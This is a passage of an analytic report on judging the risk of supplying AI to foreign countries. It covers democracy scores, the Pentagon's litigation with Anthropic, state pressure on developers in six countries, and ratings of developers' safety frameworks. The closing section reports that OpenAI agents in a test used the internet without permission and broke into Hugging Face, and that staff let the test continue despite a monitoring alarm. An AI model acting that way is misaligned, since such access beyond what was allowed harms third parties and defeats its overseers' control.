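Of the six countries, the United States, which exports most of the technology, has had the sharpest recent change. According to V-Dem, its liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 during 2025, the largest one-year drop in its history, and returned to its 1965 level. Hungary under Viktor Orbán took more than four years to fall as far, and India under Narendra Modi about a decade. The index for constraints by Congress fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61, while the one for courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. As evidence, V-Dem notes that President Trump signed 225 executive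 orders that year while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all minor, and that the administration repeatedly canceled or redirected spending that Congress had approved.

Freedom House lowered the United States' score by 3 points to 81, and still rated the country Free. The score matches South Africa's and is the lowest US score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). The reasons for the cut included weaker checks and balances, threats to nonviolent political speech and weaker safeguards against corruption.

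Both organizations lowered their scores from the previous year, V-Dem by about a quarter and Freedom House by less than 4 percent. Some of the difference probably comes from Freedom House's method, which discourages large changes from one year to the next.

V-Dem's principal investigators consider some of the report's conclusions about the world overstated. They note that the liberal democracy scores of 175 out of 179 countries did not change significantly during 2025. But they don't dispute the American result, which they call "the big story" of the year.

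Little and Meng objected that experts' moods drive the ratings of global trends. That objection is stronger here than in a comparison between countries, because this is a change within a single year that experts found alarming. Freedom House also has a grievance, since American cuts to foreign aid hurt it, although HeraldNet's *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world* notes that its ratings project takes no government money. Still, the dismissals of inspectors general and the canceled spending were real.

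How long the damage will last is less clear. A legislature controlled by the president's party often investigates him less, so some of the fall may reflect who held Congress in 2025 rather than what Congress can still do. This may become clearer after the next Congress takes office in January 2027. If hearings and subpoenas resume and the administration complies, the legislative score should recover quickly. V-Dem found that most earlier reversals of such declines came around the end of the first electoral cycle.

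The episode is mainly a warning against using very low values of p in the calculation. An assessor in 2023 would have had little reason to expect such a fall within two years, and a ten-year grant made then would still have seven years to run.

### Stable regimes and stable policies

Regime stability is the chance that a country will keep its system of government, and policy stability is the chance that its government will keep the same goals. A country can have one without the other.

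A low p is reassuring only if the country's institutions were good to begin with. The same families have ruled the United Arab Emirates since independence in 1971, and the country's ratings have barely moved in ten years. A supplier can be fairly confident that these families will still rule in 2031, and that no independent court will stop them.

Autocracies can also change policy abruptly, because few people have to agree. China kept some of the world's strictest Covid rules for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022. Succession is another risk. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. Its leader, Xi Jinping, is 73 and has no obvious successor.

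On balance, the evidence slightly favors the view that democracies keep their international promises better than other states. In 1999, Brett Ashley Leeds argued that democratic leaders find it easier to make credible commitments, because voters can punish them for breaking their word, but harder to adjust when circumstances change. She found that two democracies or two autocracies were more likely to cooperate with each other than a democracy and an autocracy were, which suggests that having similar institutions helps cooperation, whatever their type.

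In a 2009 study of military alliances, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that autocracies were more likely to break their alliances when a new leader relied on different groups in society from the previous one. The same change made little difference in democracies. Mattes, Leeds and Royce Carroll found a similar pattern in United Nations votes in 2015. An autocracy's promises therefore seem to depend more than a democracy's on the leader who made them.

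Other researchers disagree. In 2004, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued that democracies may be less reliable when an ally needs help in a war, because changing majorities pull policy in different directions. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that the rule of law predicted compliance with monetary rules better than democracy did. Her result fits the telecom criteria's emphasis on courts.

All of this research concerns formal commitments, but most American policy on AI exports involves no formal commitment. The Diffusion rule lasted about four months before the government abandoned it. Its draft replacement spent 15 days in review, the order against Anthropic's models lasted 19 days in its strictest form, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost and regained early access within about two weeks. Only the Diffusion rule's reversal followed a change of president. The others happened within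 one administration, so a buyer can't protect itself by tracking election dates.

How long a promise lasts depends heavily on its legal form. The United States made its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, without a vote of approval in Congress, and left it in 2018. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with India, which Congress approved in 2008, has survived every change of president since. Two cases prove little, and Iran was a much more controversial partner, but a foreign buyer that wants American chips for the next decade should prefer a promise that needs a vote to undo.

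### Matching the length of a grant to the institutions

The practical rule is to give irreversible grants only where confidence in the institutions is high and to keep grants short or easy to cancel everywhere else. The formula can be turned around to show how long is too long. If a supplier will accept a risk t that the institutions break down while the recipient still has the capability, the longest acceptable period is

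n = ln(1 − t) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With t set at 5 percent, a country with a p of 8 percent qualifies for about seven months, one with 3 percent for about 20 months, and one with 0.5 percent for about ten years. The choice of t is political and should depend on how much damage the capability could do.

The following examples use an invented country with a p of 3 percent. It holds fair elections, but the government is putting pressure on its courts.

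**Hosted access.** The country's tax office wants to use a frontier model to find errors in company accounts. The supplier offers a one-year contract, checks every three months for agreed warning signs (a postponed election, a dismissed auditor or an open refusal to obey a court), and can switch off access within a day. Over five years of renewals there is a 14 percent chance of a breakdown, but the new rulers would have the model for only about six weeks on average before the next check, so their expected access is six days. The supplier can accept this even though five years is well beyond the 20-month limit, because the period that counts is the gap between checks. It should publish the warning signs in the contract so that the tax office can tell a justified cut-off from a political one.

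**Chips.** A company in the same country wants 20,000 advanced chips for a data center. If the chips stay useful for five years, the chance of a breakdown in that time is again 14 percent, but the new rulers could seize the chips, which would have about two and a half years of useful life left on average. The expected time under their control is then about four months, roughly 20 times as long as with hosted access.

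The supplier could deliver 5,000 chips at the start of each of the first four years and stop if the institutions fail. On average, this reduces the number of chips that a bad government would inherit during the five years from about 2,800 to about 1,900. The reduction is useful but limited, because all 20,000 chips are in place by the fourth year. Staging also makes the project harder to finance, since few investors will pay for a full-sized building when three quarters of the equipment depends on later approvals. The seller can reduce that problem by committing in advance to the conditions for each delivery, but this helps little if the seller's own government changes its export rules every few months.

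The defense ministry wants its own copy of a frontier model's weights and promises to delete it on request. A new government could refuse, so the promise does not shorten the exposure. The copy does not wear out, but it adds less to the country's abilities as open-weight models catch up with the frontier, which has recently taken them 4 to 14 months. If that continues, the transfer matters for about a year and the risk is 3 percent, within the supplier's limit of 5 percent. If open developers stop publishing their best models, the transfer could matter for ten years, and the risk is 26 percent. The decision therefore depends as much on a forecast about the AI industry as on one about the country.

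Nobody can forecast with much confidence whether institutions will last as long as the capability, so the supplier should refuse to share its newest weights and offer hosted access. The ministry may reasonably object to a foreign company seeing its questions. In that case, the supplier could instead give it a copy of an older model that open-weight models already match, since a future government could download something just as good.

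## Assessing government pressure on AI developers

A government can change what an AI model does by pressuring the company that makes it, even if the country's courts and elections remain intact. Anyone who relies on the model therefore depends on both the developer and the government that can give the developer orders. An assessor can examine that dependence with four questions.

1. **What can the state legally compel?** It may be able to demand customer data, a copy of the weights, priority for its army, a change to the model or an end to foreign sales. A change to the model worries other customers most, because they may all get the changed version.
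2. **What informal means does it have?** Contracts, licenses, state capital, permission to travel and the threat of prosecution can all move a company without a formal order.
3. **Can the developer refuse and survive?** It needs a court that might rule against the government soon enough to matter, and enough income that the government doesn't control.
4. **Would outsiders learn of it?** Foreign customers can switch suppliers or renegotiate only if they know about the pressure.

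Government pressure can impose safeguards or remove them. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, and an army can demand that a developer drop its limits on surveillance. In February 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic loosen its conditions, and in June it made the company restrict who could use its models.

An assessor learns more by checking whether a legislature authorized the power, whether the government gave its reasons and whether the company could appeal than by counting only the pressure he dislikes, which amounts to grading governments by whether he agrees with them. These checks matter even for pressure he supports, because if a minister can impose a safeguard in secret, a successor can probably remove it the same way.

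### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of government pressure on an AI developer. Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model the military had already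 installed.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon insisted on a new contract term that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

It kept them for different reasons. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, though better models might remove that objection. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Using a model to combine such data for millions of people might be legal, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out.

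Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep compromised suppliers out of sensitive systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defense orders priority, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential.

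Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct *any* commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer customer emails.

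The formal paperwork followed on 3 and 4 March. On the morning of 4 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two laws, two courts, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes. Challenges to them go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
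|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
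| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, the government retreated from its main technical argument. Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of how the company had behaved in the press.

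Lin ruled that this was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The designation came one day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons for it. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it, that the company was not an adversary under the statute, and that the statute did not allow Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Anthropic lost one claim, on the separation of powers. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier rather than accept Anthropic's terms.

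A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Its reasoning depends on the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, treated Anthropic's training of Claude as manipulation because it builds in refusals to do certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

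There was little evidence of actual failures. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court relied on Anthropic's control over training, the theoretical possibility of updates, and earlier cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, a problem Anthropic had since fixed. In one of those cases, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

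The court also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Section 4713 normally requires before a designation. According to Mondaq, the majority called this harmless error because it believed that hearing from Anthropic would not have changed the decision. The court also accepted that no milder measure would have worked.

### Who has the better argument?

The Pentagon's best argument is that an army must know what its tools will do before it depends on them, and that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, criticizes the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* for discounting the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. His point holds even if the developer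 means well, because a refusal in the middle of an operation could get soldiers killed. Testing could not easily rule out every refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas as worrying at the oral argument in May that the model was "still unpredictable".

Anthropic's best reply is that this argument would apply to every AI developer, since they all train their models, and all trained models refuse some requests and are unpredictable. If that is enough for a designation, the government can designate any AI supplier it chooses. In its petition for rehearing, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking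 for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority took key parts of its reading from a dictionary, although Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind supported a different reading.

The two courts also disagree about motive, which the difference between the statutes doesn't explain. Lin found that the government wanted to punish speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin's account fits the events better. The same term had been in dispute for months without anyone in the Pentagon recording a security concern, and the government kept seeking Anthropic's help afterward, which a buyer that sincerely feared sabotage would be very unlikely to do. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its hacking-capable Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

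The Pentagon could have ended its contract for Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use in their work for the Pentagon. An assessor should treat a government's refusal to buy as ordinary bargaining, but penalties that reach a developer's other customers as pressure.

Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. At the hearing in May, she called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). Trump appointed both judges in the majority. The split is worth noticing, but it doesn't show that the majority misread the statute, and a Republican president also appointed Henderson.

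### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). A week later, 17 former security officials who had served under both parties supported the request. In their brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they note that Hegseth announced his decision four days before the formal determination and argue that the reasons came afterward. They also warn that developers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

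Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question of broad importance. That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading, which covers any supplier that trains a model. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. The prediction is reasonable, but three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced a decision by that date.

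In California, the government appealed the March preliminary order, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review reported no further action there after the permanent injunction.

For now, the Pentagon can ban Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. Mondaq advises that the ban applies to a contract only after a contracting officer directs it in writing. The aircraft maker can therefore use Claude for its customer emails, which Hegseth's original announcement would have forbidden.

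### Did refusing work?

Anthropic survived, but it estimates the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that no court has established. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Yet on 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Most developers could not absorb such a loss, and a start-up with 60 employees and one large government contract would probably have signed before the deadline.

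It is less clear that the refusal protected anyone from surveillance. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", though he was describing his main competitor. A developer can refuse to let its own model be used for a given purpose, but the government can still use another model unless every capable developer refuses or Congress prohibits the use. An assessor should therefore consider how many developers a government can turn to, as well as whether any one of them would refuse.

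### The order of 12 June

The second American case concerned who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless Anthropic got a license. It acted on national security grounds under export-control law, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California. The government did not publish what triggered the order.

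Anthropic responded to the order, which was aimed at foreigners, by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans. An online service has a customer's payment card and approximate location but usually no record of their citizenship, so a rule based on nationality is nearly impossible to apply overnight.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 the next day. Some accounts describe the restrictions on Mythos 5 as over, while others describe the model as still limited. They could both be right, because the end of a license requirement allows a developer to offer a model abroad but doesn't oblige it to. An assessor should count Fable 5 as restored but should not assume that a foreign customer could get Mythos 5. It is unclear how much of the remaining limit on Mythos 5 was the government's choice and how much was Anthropic's.

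The June order was arguably pressure for safety, since both models are very capable and the government may have had a good reason it could not publish. But it did worse than the Pentagon's designation on the fourth question, because the Pentagon's demand led to months of public argument and a court record, while foreign customers in June learned only that the service had stopped.

Courts also offer less protection against this kind of order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most licensing decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so they are left mainly with constitutional claims. Lawsuits are also slow. Even Anthropic's California lawsuit, which was unusually fast, took 17 days to produce a preliminary order, about as long as the June restrictions lasted.

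### China's powers over its developers

Western governments usually start with Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. The article requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help, and people who obstruct them can face up to 15 days' detention or criminal charges.

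Legal experts disagree about how far the law reaches. Lawyers hired by Huawei argued in 2018 that it does not authorize agencies to make a company plant hidden access in its products, and that it does not bind Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. They pointed out that cooperation must be "in accordance with the law" and that Article 8 protects the rights of citizens and organizations. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little when no court would enforce those limits against the security services. Jeremy Daum of Yale's China law center thinks that foreigners misread Article 7, which he considers a general statement of duty and not a specific power, but that the state has plenty of other ways to get what it wants.

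Daum's view fits the rest of Chinese law. The Data Security Law obliges companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data, and the Counterterrorism Law requires internet companies to provide technical access and help with decryption. A supplier assessment that quotes only Article 7 relies on the vaguest available provision. The larger difference between China and other countries is that a Chinese company has no independent body before which it can contest an order, but such an assessment tends to imply that having these laws is itself unusual.

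The party and the state also have influence inside companies. A company with at least three party members is expected to have a party cell, and the Company Law requires the company to provide the conditions the cell needs to operate. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of three board seats. Such stakes, often called golden shares, give the state influence out of proportion to its investment. They make it easier for officials to make requests privately, but they aren't proof that officials direct a company's models.

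Controls on people and capital are harder for a developer to resist. In early 2025, American newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing opened a review in January 2026. In March it reportedly barred two founders from leaving China, and in April it ordered the parties to undo the deal. Regulators have also reportedly told prominent start-ups to seek approval before accepting American money. Moving a company's headquarters abroad evidently does not end Beijing's influence if its founders can still be barred from leaving China.

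In 2026 the Chinese government also reportedly held talks on restricting exports of the strongest Chinese models. It already has most of the legal basis, because in 2020 it added several AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms, to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Restrictions could prevent the next version of a Chinese open-weight model from being released abroad, in which case a foreign company running the current version could keep using it but would slowly fall behind.

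No large Chinese developer has openly fought the state as Anthropic did. The closest business precedent is Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who criticized financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks, regulators halted the stock market listing of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months. Alibaba later paid a fine of about $2.8 billion. Both companies survived, but Ma gave up control of Ant.

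### Britain's secret order to Apple

A democracy with independent judges, such as Britain, can also secretly order a company to weaken its product. In January 2025, according to press reports, the Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Apple offers an optional setting that encrypts customers' cloud backups so that even Apple can't read them. The notice reportedly required Apple to be able to provide access to this data for users anywhere in the world.

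A minister issues these notices, and a judicial commissioner must approve them. The recipient needs the minister's permission to reveal that a notice exists. The public learned about this one only because someone told The Washington Post.

Apple did not build the access. In February 2025 it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, which left them less protected than customers elsewhere. It also challenged the notice before the surveillance tribunal. The Home Office wanted even the basic facts of the case kept secret, but in April the tribunal refused, which protected the public's ability to follow the dispute.

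Pressure from American officials produced a larger concession. They objected that the notice threatened Americans' data, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had served a new notice, limited to British users. Apple being an American company probably did more to protect non-British users than review by a British judge, who had approved the original notice.

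The case concerns stored data, not an AI model, but the act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough that it could plausibly cover a company that hosts a chatbot and keeps its users' conversations. A foreign hospital that sends patient records to a model hosted in Britain should ask whether the provider can read them, since it has less to hand over if it holds no readable copy. The American system has a similar problem. Yahoo fought a secret surveillance order in 2007 and 2008 and lost, and the public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013.

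### Six countries on the four questions

France can also pressure companies in ways that don't look like orders. In August 2024 it arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, on charges related to crimes that users committed on the platform, and barred him from leaving the country during the investigation. Weeks later, Telegram announced that it would give authorities more data about suspects. The charges may well be justified, but they show how quickly prosecution can change a company's policy. The state also has a financial link to Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, through an investment by the public investment bank Bpifrance. France debated encryption publicly, and in March 2025 its National Assembly rejected a proposal that would have made messaging services give the police access.

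India has applied informal pressure directly to AI developers. In March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that offended officials, the technology ministry advised platforms to get permission before releasing "untested" AI models. It withdrew the permission requirement two weeks later, after industry protests. The advisory's legal force was doubtful, but a company that needs the ministry's goodwill might have obeyed anyway.

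The United Arab Emirates' government is closely tied to the country's AI developers. A government research institute builds the Falcon models, and the chairman of the AI company G42 is also the country's national security adviser. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether such a developer could refuse its government. But G42 has also yielded to pressure from the American government, removing Chinese equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

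| Country | What the state can compel | Informal means | Can a developer refuse and survive? | Would outsiders learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Data, export limits and priority for defense orders; forced changes to a model are untested | Very strong: contracts, designations, public threats | A rich one can, at a high cost | Often, if the company speaks out; surveillance orders can be secret |
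| China | Data and technical help, under several broad laws | Very strong: party cells, stakes, travel, capital | Quiet bargaining is possible, open refusal is very risky | Rarely, mostly through leaks |
| United Kingdom | Data and changes to a product, by secret notice | Moderate | Yes, by appealing or withdrawing a product | Only through a leak or a tribunal ruling |
| France | Data and help with decryption | Moderate to strong: investment, contracts, prosecution | Probably, through French and European courts | Usually for new laws and prosecutions, less so for intelligence requests |
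| India | Data, decryption and the blocking of services | Strong: advisories, licenses, police | Large foreign companies can, smaller local ones less easily | Sometimes; many blocking orders are confidential |
| United Arab Emirates | Almost anything, in practice | The state owns or leads the main developers | Hardly a meaningful question | Unlikely |

The table ranks countries differently from a democracy index. On legal power to make a company alter its product in secret, Britain is closer to China than its democracy ratings would suggest. Britain differs from China in how a company can respond, since Apple could appeal, withdraw the feature and keep selling phones. France has had fewer public tests of this kind than Britain, so its row deserves less confidence.

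### What courts can protect

Courts narrowed the American government's pressure. Without the California ruling, Hegseth's ban could have applied to every company that sells to the Pentagon and uses Claude, even for nonmilitary work. The lawsuit also forced the government to produce and defend its memorandum, which is how outsiders know that the argument about hidden access failed. Nothing similar happened in the Chinese cases.

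But a government with several legal tools needs only one to succeed, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes about the two designations. The surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. Judges also hesitate to interfere during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the military gets AI during an active conflict. Anthropic was therefore subject to the designation for more than five months before a ruling on whether it was lawful.

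The rulings also offer limited protection, because neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The cases were about a company's right to speak, its right to a hearing and the meaning of two procurement laws. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the Pentagon can buy a model without limits on these uses from another developer.

A court also hears only from companies that refuse a government's demands. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and the easiest way to avoid it is to agree in private. An absence of lawsuits in a country therefore doesn't show whether its developers are free from pressure or giving in to it. Contract terms are better evidence. If several developers drop the same restriction within a few months of a government's demand, the demand probably worked, even if all of them call the change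 voluntary.

Foreign customers are in the weakest position. The D.C. Circuit case will not determine whether a French bank regains access to its model after an export order, and the bank would struggle to bring its own case. It can better protect itself in advance by keeping a second supplier under a different government and an open-weight model it can run on its own machines.

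## Assessing the developer's own conduct and security

A developer can cause harm without any pressure from a government. It may release a model that it has barely tested, guard the weights badly, or, as OpenAI did in July 2026, lose control of a model during a test. Six things are worth examining in any developer, whatever country it is based in.

- **Safety framework.** A published policy should state which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, and what the company will do when a model reaches them.
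- **Follow-through.** Test reports should appear with each release, so that outsiders can compare them with the policy.
- **Protection of weights.** An assessor needs to know how many people and automated accounts can reach the weights, and whether a hired team has tried to steal them.
- **Incident disclosure.** Three dates matter: when an incident began, when the company noticed it and when it told anyone.
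- **Ownership and control.** Someone other than the chief executive should be able to block a release.
- **Willingness to delay.** Holding back a model at a real cost is better evidence than a promise to do so.

Most research concerns the frameworks, because anyone can read them. Companies rarely reveal how they protect their weights.

### What twelve companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) graded the twelve that had appeared. The researchers, at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, turned practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries into 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving more credit for firm commitments ("we will") than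 for tentative ones ("we may consider").

The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis covers how much danger it would accept and how it would measure that danger. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

The overall scores ran from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18. These were the main gaps:

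- Eight companies scored zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories, such as biological weapons and hacking, and the other four scored 10 percent.
- All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used words like "severe" that nobody can measure.
- The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent.
- Only Anthropic clearly had an executive responsible for these risks, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits.
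- No company promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies' choices rather than missing science. For example, Amazon scored 74 percent for describing how it protects model weights, while xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored zero.

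The study scores companies on their promises, so a company could earn the points for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor. It could also break a promise, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the test report that its framework called for. Ambitious promises are easier to make when a company's models are too weak to trigger them, which may be why firms outside the leading five had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with 24 percent, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

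### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The grades follow the American school scale, from A (4 points) to F (close to zero).

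| Developer | Home | SaferAI framework score | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | United States | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | United States | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | No framework | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No framework | D− (0.87) |
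| xAI | United States | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | China | No framework | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | France | No framework | F (0.33) |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 24% | Not graded |
| Naver | South Korea | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Canada | 8% | Not graded |

The American companies Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Magic, a start-up, scored between 11 and 18 percent in the SaferAI study and are not in the index.

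No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers how well companies have prepared for AI that might escape human control. The experts also criticized Anthropic, the top scorer, for its military work. Its chief executive admitted he did not know how Claude had been used in connection with an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

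The experts decided how to weight factors within each domain, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential. They relied mostly on public documents and had to assume that official company reports were true. They couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights. In the safety frameworks domain, they worked with SaferAI's indicators, so agreement between the two evaluations there adds little confirmation.

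Some indicators favor companies that cooperate with the institute or share its politics. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organized against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though a careful company could reasonably refuse to sign.

The institute's summary ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its use of outside testers. A month after the cutoff for evidence, OpenAI lost control of one of those tests. The index had measured how much OpenAI tested, but not whether it could contain a dangerous model during testing.

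### Who can block a release?

Anthropic consults a trust outside its board on changes to its safety policy. OpenAI's board has a safety committee and can reverse management's decisions, but executives can act without the company's internal safety advisers. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. The experts found no defined decision-making authority in xAI's framework.

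These arrangements are hard to judge until a conflict tests them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff had at least two warnings before the company's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

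The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later.

Judging by the three dates, OpenAI was very slow to notice the incident but disclosed it quickly once it knew. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and the discovery.

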